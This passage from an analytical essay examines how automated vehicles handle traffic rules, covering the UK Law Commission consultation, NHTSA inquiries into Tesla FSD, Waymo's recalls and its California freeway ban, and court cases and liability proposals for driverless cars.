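In 2020 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS estimated how much safety might depend on these choices. They sorted drivers' errors by type in more than 5,000 American crashes that federal investigators had examined in detail. Failures to see or notice a hazard accounted for 24% of the crashes. Another 10% involved a driver incapacitated, for instance, by alcohol or sleep. If automated vehicles prevented only these two kinds of crash, about two-thirds of the crashes would remain.

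Errors in planning and deciding, such as speeding or making an illegal manoeuvre, contributed to about 40% of the crashes. Better sensors wouldn't prevent these crashes if the car drove as fast as an impatient owner wanted. Mueller and colleagues concluded that developers must put safety ahead of riders' preferences when the two conflict.

News reports tended to give the two-thirds figure, which overstates the effect of those preferences. That figure includes crashes in which a driver misjudged what someone else would do or lost control, and software may well handle both better than people. An industry-backed education group objected on these grounds. The 40% figure is more relevant, though it too covers more than speed. It also reflects how people drove themselves, and if Basu and colleagues are right, many of them would choose a car that drives more gently when they are passengers.

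### Three questions for the British public

Between November 2018 and February 2019, the bodies that advise on law reform in Britain asked directly whether automated vehicles should ever depart from road rules. The summary of the consultation, Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles*, put forward three cases: exceeding the speed limit within the police tolerance, mounting the pavement (the sidewalk), and edging forward through pedestrians who are blocking the road. The published analysis of responses, Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), gives these totals:

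| Should an automated vehicle ever... | Answers | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| exceed the limit within the tolerance? | 123 | about 60 |
| mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle? | 124 | 70 |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 |

The 178 respondents chose to take part, and included carmakers, lawyers, insurers and cycling groups as well as private individuals. Their answers are not poll results, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the counts.

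Supporters of allowing some speeding mostly gave safety reasons. Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry when it detects a broken-down vehicle ahead in its own lane, and has to speed up to get past the lorry in time. Canada's transport ministry argued for keeping up with the flow of traffic, citing research that differences in speed contribute to crashes. Others wanted a car to be able to slow gently when it enters a lower limit. Nobody wanted automated vehicles to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.

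Opponents thought a car in Amey's position should already have left room to slow down. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, added that a manufacturer could hardly escape liability for a collision after deliberately programming the car to break the law. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, feared that any tolerance for speeding would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for buyers.

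The best objection probably came from Phil Goodwin, a transport professor. He argued that the tolerance allows for inaccurate speedometers and for drivers whose attention lapses briefly. An automated vehicle should have neither problem, so it doesn't need the allowance. The Crown Prosecution Service was blunter: "Tolerances relate to enforcement of the speed limit."

The RAC, a motoring organisation, submitted a survey of 2,201 motorists, who were much more permissive. 68% would allow speeding within the tolerance to help maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid sharp braking at a lower limit, and 85% in the interests of safety. But each question assumed that speeding would have the stated benefit, and the experts disagreed about whether it helps traffic flow or safety. The survey therefore shows only that most motorists would accept speeding if it had these benefits.

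Mounting the pavement, which is an offence in Britain, raised a harder conflict between rules. One statute makes an exception for saving life and similar emergencies, but an older one for England and Wales doesn't. Most supporters thought an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver, and several would allow it only at very low speed. Opponents pointed out that people on the pavement have no protection, and that the car's sensors may not detect someone coming out of a doorway. In a separate poll of 35 people by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 said a car should never mount the pavement, partly because deaf and blind people might not know that an ambulance was coming.

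Support fell to 37% when the only purpose was to keep traffic moving. Respondents seem to have distinguished a good reason for breaking a rule from mere convenience, much as the judges in *Tedla* and *Robinson* did.

Edging through pedestrians drew the strongest reactions, and one respondent couldn't believe that anyone was contemplating it. About 60 were firmly against it. Charles Fox, who studies how pedestrians and automated vehicles negotiate for space, gave the main argument in favour. If people know that a car will always stop, they can step in front of it whenever they like, and it may never get anywhere. He thinks the car therefore has to pose a small but credible threat of harm.

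This would be awkward to defend in court, even though it may be true as game theory. A company that programmed in a small chance of hitting people in order to make progress would have chosen that risk deliberately and put a value on it. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, proposed a more workable distinction, under which a car might creep forward to encourage people to give way but would never be allowed to touch them. Other respondents suggested a spoken warning or a route that avoids crowds.

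The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission took no position on any of the three questions. They concluded that nobody could write precise rules for every situation, and suggested a forum where developers and regulators could work out how existing rules apply. Britain has since adopted by statute a general standard of careful and competent driving.

### Waymo's limit and Tesla's profiles

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now describes its cars as built to follow posted limits, so it has largely given up the position Dolgov defended in 2014. A robotaxi company has good reasons to follow the limits, since it has no owner at the wheel to take the blame for speeding and its passengers lose only a minute or so on a typical trip.

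Tesla has left more of the choice to the driver, who can select a speed profile in FSD that sets how fast the car goes and how readily it changes lanes. By late 2025 the profiles ran from "Sloth" through "Chill", "Standard" and "Hurry" to "Mad Max". Tesla introduced "Mad Max" that October, describing it as faster than "Hurry" and quicker to change lanes. Drivers soon posted videos of cars exceeding the speed limit in this mode. NHTSA said that it was in contact with Tesla about the mode and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

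The profile applies on every road. An owner who picks "Hurry" on an empty interstate may not be thinking of the street outside a school, and cannot specify how much extra risk is acceptable there. The owner also chooses only a driving style, and the software works out the actual speeds, although the owner gets the ticket.

Some speeding is a mistake caused by faulty perception, like missing a stop sign. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, according to a September 2026 headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

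### The federal inquiry and the school-zone petition

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,882,566 Teslas into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Reuters (2025) reported that the agency had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The cars had run red lights or driven against the direction of traffic while changing lanes. According to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes involving its so-called full self-driving*, many drivers said the car had given no warning.

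Few raters would like the violations that prompted the inquiry, and hardly any drivers commit them habitually. Speeding with traffic wasn't among them. The inquiry therefore tests whether FSD can follow rules that everyone accepts, and has little bearing on whether it may break rules that drivers commonly ignore.

By early December the reports known to NHTSA had risen to 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated December 3, the agency told Tesla it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for at least one of them to February 23. That appears to be the latest official step, and NHTSA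 has announced neither a recall nor the end of its investigation.

The newer case does concern speed. On September 23, 2026, the agency received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, and on October 9 it opened a file to evaluate the claim. The robotaxis are Model Ys and Cybercabs running Tesla's automated driving system, which does all the driving without a human watching the road. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 of these vehicles and four incidents, three of them from social media videos, with no crashes or injuries recorded.

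Fred Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the figure of 1,000 includes cars that Tesla has registered in Texas but isn't yet using. He also notes that videos from the Austin launch in June 2025 already showed robotaxis speeding. Tesla had only about a dozen robotaxis at the time, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025).

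Three videos are weak evidence of how the fleet behaves, but if the claim is right, the behavior would be difficult to defend. Texas treats posted limits as presumptive, so Tesla could in principle argue that a higher speed was reasonable. But a school zone has a lower limit because children may run into the road. Based on the earlier braking figures, a car that could barely stop in time for a child at 20 miles an hour would hit the child at nearly 26 if it had been going 30.

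Tesla also couldn't point to an owner's choice of profile. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla decides how fast it travels.

NHTSA hadn't decided whether to grant the petition as of mid-October, according to Claims Journal. Under federal rules, it has 120 days from receipt to decide, which Lambert calculates will end about January 21, 2027. If it grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which can end in a recall.

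## Closed lanes and police signals in California

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and California barred them from its freeways. A developer can at least argue that its cars should speed or roll through stop signs, since many people do so on purpose, but hardly anyone means to drive into a closed lane. Raters, passengers and courts would all condemn it, so getting a car to detect that the road has changed and obey the cones or the police officer is harder than choosing between their standards.

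### From Phoenix to Highway 101

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. According to the recall report it filed the following June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

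Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the seven cars with his fiancée, said they "felt completely helpless." He told a local television station that the car sped up to 70 miles an hour in the construction lane and that nobody answered their calls for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 cars. It said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and was sometimes "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Some cars may therefore have detected the cones and driven between them to avoid a hazard the software ranked as worse.

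The fix addressed both causes. According to the July update Waymo filed with NHTSA, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on July 29, perhaps because passengers had to wait longer.

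The problem came back between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars slow down across the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, driving briefly onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

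The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants Waymo's permits, issued its order on November 11. News of it came out only on November 17, but the DMV confirmed the earlier date in an email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order restricts both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying passengers and one for testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

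DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained the decision in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people and equipment were at work, even after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

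Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other cities where it offered them, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept running on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 20 it announced two recalls, one over closed lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

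Waymo's only remedy so far for the closed-lane problem is to keep its cars off freeways. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and the DMV does not appear to have lifted its order by early December.

Waymo has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points out that nobody was hurt. But the spring and autumn figures add up to 24 entries. By the same arithmetic as for Tesla's rolling stops, 24 entries without a collision rule out only a collision risk higher than about one in eight per entry. Even a risk well below that would be unacceptable at 70 miles an hour next to people on foot.

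### Obeying a person

Most of the traffic code doesn't change from day to day, so a car can get much of it from maps and road signs. A closure or an officer's hand signal temporarily overrides part of it. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to disregard the usual rules and do what an officer tells them. For example, a driver with a green light has to stop if an officer signals "stop".

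Waymo's cars stopped when an officer signalled but might not stay stopped, and could then enter the junction without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the second recall. The defect affected software from before September 17, so Waymo had apparently fixed it two months before announcing the recall.

A human who drove like this could hardly cite custom as a defence, because drivers don't customarily ignore police officers. In the traffic break, copying the drivers around it would probably have kept the car behind the police. Even drivers who have never heard the term hang back when patrol cars with flashing lights spread out across the freeway, partly because everyone else does.

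Arguing that the software misread the scene also wouldn't help Waymo much, because the test of reasonable care is objective and a driver who fails to notice a line of cones in plain view has usually been careless. Waymo's position worsened during the year. Prior knowledge counted against the driver on the icy hill in *Caristo*, and by November Waymo had known about its trouble with construction zones for more than six months.

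A fleet operator can also take precautions that an ordinary motorist can't. Road agencies publish many planned closures in advance, and a company can send the list to every car before work begins. Waymo's June fix included a step meant to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them. A jury might therefore expect more of Waymo than of a driver who comes across a closure without warning.

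### Moving out of the school bus's way

A year earlier, Waymo's cars had broken an even clearer rule. State laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the signals end. The rule protects children who may be crossing in front of the bus, where an approaching driver often can't see them.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo that failed to remain stopped for a school bus. The Waymo approached from a side street and passed in front of the bus while the bus's stop arm and front crossing gate were out.

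Waymo explained the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were delaying the bus, and made it drive on to get out of the way. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm.

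Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the defect. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and decided on the recall on December 2. The new software no longer gives moving out of the way priority over the requirement to stay put.

This resembles the freeway defect. Avoiding hazards and not blocking a bus are both good driving, and a rater would reward them in most clips. The software erred because it let a useful consideration override a duty that should nearly always come first. A system that adds up points for good and bad driving can make the same mistake, and a rulebook avoids it only if it ranks the duties correctly.

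Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest tens of millions of illegal passes each school year. The comparison may help show how much danger the defect added, but, as in *Robinson*, it does not excuse breaking the law.

Waymo also noted that the cars' sensors kept scanning for pedestrians as the cars passed the bus, but the bus can hide a child from sensors as well as from drivers.

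The recall may not have fixed every cause. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by late November, more than the 12 citations that Waymo traced to this defect. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry into Waymo's cars illegally passing Austin's school buses.

### What a five-second clip would catch

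Waymo's published rating scheme, in which people score five-second trajectories, would catch some of these failures. If a clip shows a car driving between two cones into a closed lane, any attentive rater will mark it down. But after the standard deductions for safety and legality, the trajectory would still get a passing score of 6 out of 10.

The scheme would miss much of what led up to that moment. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. The federal manual on traffic signs suggests putting the first warning of a freeway lane closure about a mile ahead, which is 54 seconds away at that speed. A careful driver starts looking for a gap in the next lane at that first sign. A clip that begins at the cones can show only how well the car copes after ignoring the sign. If the clip begins inside the construction zone, every trajectory being rated starts from the wrong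 place, and the least bad one may score well.

The scheme would do worse on the cars that stopped and then set off again. Clips begin around when the recorded car starts to respond, which for a school bus or a police officer means when it brakes. If the car brakes smoothly, waits ten seconds and then drives past the stop arm, the clip ends before the violation and the raters see only a good stop. They would see the violation only if someone who already suspected the problem chose a later starting point for the clip.

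A developer could use longer clips, or write a test that fails any car that moves while the stop arm is out. The test would be cheaper and wouldn't need a rater's opinion, since the answer is already set by law. But it covers only situations that somebody has thought of. Engineers can write a test for school buses fairly easily, but a traffic break is harder because no single frame contains the instruction, and the patrol cars' movements make sense only over a longer stretch of road.

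### Notices instead of tickets

Until 2026, police in California couldn't ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, such as passing a stopped school bus, because the ticket had to name a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They had to let it go, and the department explained online that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". Driverless cars could still get parking tickets, which go to the vehicle's owner, and Waymo's cars received 589 in San Francisco in 2024.

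The state legislature had already passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. The California DMV first invited comments on the detailed rules in April 2025 and revised the text twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the rules won approval on April 28, 2026. Since July 1, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company behind it, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

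News reports often call these notices tickets, but the notice itself carries no fine. The company has to report it to the DMV, which can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. This seems sensible, because a fine of a few hundred dollars may change how one person drives but is unlikely to matter much to a company of Waymo's size, whereas losing access to freeways would. The drawback is that an isolated violation may have no visible consequence, and the public can't easily tell whether anyone followed it up.

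According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the same law lets local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone and send it to the companies, whose cars must then stay out or leave. A company whose cars don't comply may face permit restrictions or suspension. With such a zone, the car doesn't have to interpret an officer's gestures, but the zones are meant for emergencies, not routine roadworks.

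The DMV doesn't seem to have published a count of the notices police have issued. Groveman didn't mention any when he explained the freeway order, which was based on the incursions. The DMV can evidently act without waiting for many notices, so the notices may matter most for smaller violations that would otherwise go unrecorded.

Other states let police cite a company for an autonomous vehicle's traffic violations. Texas does so by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. Arizona officers can also cite the company, but they don't always do so. In June 2024, a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into the oncoming lane, and the dispatch record reads "unable to issue citation to computer".

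### An 82% reduction in injury crashes

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In November 2026 Fortune reported, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

These percentages compare crash rates per mile. Waymo counts all the crashes its driverless cars are involved in, including those that were someone else's fault, and divides by the miles they drive. The human rate has to be estimated. In a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues estimated it from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same cities, adjusting for unreported crashes and for where in each city Waymo's cars drove.

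Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends somewhat on those adjustments, but the gap is too big for them to explain most of it. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims, which reflect fault more closely, over 25 million miles. It also found reductions, of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in injury claims.

One reason the DMV could call the freeway driving an imminent hazard despite the 82% figure is that the figure describes mostly city driving. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, in a few areas, and suspended that service for part of 2026. Kusano and colleagues' benchmark excluded freeways.

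The figure also counts only crashes that hurt someone, so the closed-lane incidents don't affect it. Even if all 13 of the spring incidents had injured someone, it would have changed very little. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction leaves 194. Adding 13 brings the total to 207, a reduction of about 81%. A regulator who watched only the average could miss a serious and fixable danger to one group, in this case road workers at night.

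One reasonable argument against the order is that some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will go by human-driven car, and if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways as well, a few of those passengers will be hurt as a result. Supporting this argument requires a crash rate for driverless freeway driving, which the 82% figure is not. The argument also assumes that making passengers safer justifies the danger to road workers, which the DMV doesn't have to accept when the company could learn to avoid the cones.

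The order is also fairly narrow, because it bars Waymo only from freeways. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where most of its good record comes from. By contrast, the DMV suspended all of its rival Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

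## What courts have asked of automated driving

California's DMV could order Waymo off the freeways before anyone was hurt, but a court has to wait for an injured person to sue. That person can bring a negligence claim, arguing that the car drove carelessly, and the court then judges what the car did in that incident. Or they can bring a product liability claim, arguing that the company sold a badly designed car, and the court then judges a design that every car in the fleet shares.

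American courts have decided several product liability cases about driver assistance, but none appears to have ruled on whether a driverless car drove with reasonable care.

### Two ways to sue

A product can be defective because the factory built it wrongly, the maker gave inadequate warnings, or the design is unsafe. Every car with the same software version runs the same code, so lawsuits over automated driving are mostly about design and warnings.

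The test for a defective design varies by state because, as Keating (2024) points out in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, American common law comes from "fifty separate sovereign states". Under the Third Restatement, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design, so an injured person there can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

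The Florida test depends on how safe people expect a product to be, not on how they would like it to behave, so it differs from a rater preference even though it may sound like one. For example, a buyer who wants a fast car can still expect it to stop at red lights.

The alternative-design test is closer to the Hand formula, since it compares the cost of a change with the harm it would prevent. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", meaning the injured person needn't prove carelessness. Bryan Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, disputes the label in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019). He calls strict product liability a "zombie regime" because a design claim still requires a showing of fault.

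### One red light, two lawsuits

Suppose a car runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, and the claim is worth $60,000. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $20,000.

If a person was driving, this is an easy case. A traffic camera shows the colour of the light, and the doctrine of negligence per se normally determines whether the driver was careless. The cyclist needs the video and some medical records, and the driver's insurer will probably settle.

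If software was driving and the cyclist can only sue over the design, the video proves much less. It shows that the car ran the light but not why. The software may have failed to detect the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or given another hazard priority. The company holds the evidence and will probably call much of it a trade secret. The cyclist may need an expert to propose a different design, show that it would have stopped the car, and answer the company's likely reply that the change would have caused more crashes elsewhere.

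Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, treats expert preparation and discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, as central to such cases. If a cyclist with an injured leg needs two experts at $50,000 each, proving the claim could cost more than the damages would cover. The company might well pay anyway to avoid publicity, but its offer will reflect what the cyclist could afford to prove.

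Casey thinks people exaggerate this difficulty. Under an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from the accident alone, so nobody has to find the faulty line of code. An automated car also records its surroundings in far more detail than any witness could. According to Casey, companies had reported more than 80 crashes of fully automated vehicles in California by 2019, and ordinary methods of assigning fault had dealt with all of them. The Third Restatement also lets courts infer a defect from some accidents.

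This answer works well for the red light, since a car that works properly doesn't run red lights. It is weaker when the driving was debatable, because the car's records may show exactly how it changed lanes without showing whether a better design would have done so differently.

### Nilsson v. General Motors

The first lawsuit to allege that a car itself drove negligently arose from a lane change. On December 7, 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was travelling at 12 miles an hour in the centre lane of Oak Street in San Francisco. It began to move left into a gap, but a minivan ahead slowed, the gap shrank, and the Bolt returned to the centre lane. Oscar Nilsson, who had been riding his motorcycle between the centre and right lanes at about 17 miles an hour, had moved into the space behind the Bolt. The two vehicles touched, and Nilsson fell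 and injured his neck and shoulder.

Nilsson sued GM in January 2018 and did not bring a product liability claim. The complaint alleged that GM owed him a duty to have its vehicle obey traffic laws and breached it because the car "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane", according to his lawyers' announcement, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018). Casey believes this was probably the first American court filing to accuse a robot of operating itself negligently.

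GM reportedly admitted in its answer that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving, but denied that the car had failed to do so. The admission matters because GM accepted the standard that applies to human drivers when it could have argued that a car isn't a person and owes nobody a duty. But GM risked little by admitting this, since it had a decent case on the facts, and one defendant's admission doesn't bind any other company or court.

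Nilsson alleged in his complaint that the Bolt left the lane and then suddenly swerved back into him. GM reported to California regulators that he moved into the lane while the Bolt was re-centring and glanced off its side. Police blamed him in their report for passing on the right when it wasn't safe, although his lawyer said he received no citation, according to The Star's *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018).

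A jury could have decided this case without seeing any code. Motorcyclists can legally ride between lanes in California, so a careful driver who gives up on a lane change should check that the space behind is still empty. A rater watching a clip of the same few seconds might have approved of the Bolt abandoning the lane change as the gap shrank, particularly if the motorcycle was hard to see.

The parties settled before a jury heard the case. They filed a joint notice of settlement on May 30, 2018, and did not disclose the terms, but Nilsson's lawyer said he was satisfied. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, ask why GM would settle on terms apparently favourable to Nilsson after the police had blamed him. They suggest that GM may have feared bad publicity or a jury's reaction to an exotic technology. Companies settle winnable cases for many reasons, so the settlement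 doesn't show that the Bolt drove carelessly.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

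McGee settled separately, and the case against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025. Judge Beth Bloom had already thrown out claims that Tesla built this particular car wrongly and that it negligently misrepresented Autopilot. She let the jury decide the claims about the car's design and warnings, and whether Tesla owed punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to any compensation for the victims.

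Nobody disputed that a careful driver would have stopped. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and did too little to check that they were watching. The car measured attention mostly by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies, the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged people to trust the system too much.

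Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, entirely. In a statement reproduced by Cases of Note (2025), Tesla said he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

The jury deliberated for less than a day, Claims Journal reported. On August 1, it found that Tesla had sold the car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm, and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, gives the compensation for each side of the case, from which Tesla's share follows:

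| | Full award | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The verdict gives little guidance on how software should drive, but it shows that a company can share the blame for a crash when a distracted driver breaks the traffic code, if the company's design made the distraction more likely or more dangerous. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concluded that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. That may be right, but this jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver. Most of what Tesla owes is punitive damages.

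The punitive damages are now the main point of dispute. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before trial to limit them to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the whole $129 million, or $387 million, in which case the $200 million award is within the limit.

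In early 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that on July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. A state bill to restrict the liability of makers of these systems had stalled in committee in March. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

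### Verdicts, settlements and allegations

Two earlier juries sided with Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October, a jury in Riverside, California, found, nine to three, that a manufacturing defect did not cause a crash that killed Micah Lee and badly injured his two passengers. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court held that the family of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 hit a truck while on Autopilot, had not shown enough to seek punitive damages from Tesla. That ruling, by a state court applying state law, is in tension with the $200 million in punitive damages that a federal jury in Miami awarded six months later.

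Other prominent cases ended in settlements. Tesla settled in April 2024 with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the company settled with her relatives within days. Cruise settled with the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco. Companies have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so Tesla's record at trial probably makes its legal position look stronger than it is.

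The suits reported in 2026 have not yet produced any findings of liability. In June, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and a driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The family blames the design of the driver assistance. Federal investigators have since found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding will help Tesla, but the Miami jury heard a similar argument and still assigned the company a third of the fault.

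Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes a different dispute, about whether Tesla misled buyers. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that a car drove badly.

No court seems to have held Waymo or any other robotaxi company liable in 2026 for how a driverless car drove. A company of Waymo's size almost certainly receives injury claims, but insurers can settle them without a trial, and the terms usually stay private.

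### The Computer Driver

If a taxi company's employee runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can normally sue the company for the employee's negligence. If software is driving, there is no employee. The cyclist can accuse engineers of careless work, but then the lawsuit is about engineering rather than driving. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislatures to fill this gap.

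*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category called the "computer driver". A court would ask whether the software drove negligently, as it would ask of a human driver, and if so the manufacturer would pay. The software wouldn't become a legal person or own anything. Existing rules on shared fault would still apply, so a cyclist who was 20% to blame would recover 80% of the loss in most states. States would continue to regulate driving, and the federal government equipment.

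*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) includes the standard in its draft legal definitions, under which a computer driver is negligent if it fails to "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), a summary for general readers, adds that the benchmark is a reasonable driver rather than an average one.

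Under this rule, the cyclist with the broken leg needs roughly the same evidence as before, mainly the traffic camera footage. The manufacturer can still offer any excuse that would work for a human driver. In his *Written Testimony* to Congress, Koopman (2023) argued that product liability should be a last resort, not the only option after a car runs a red light.

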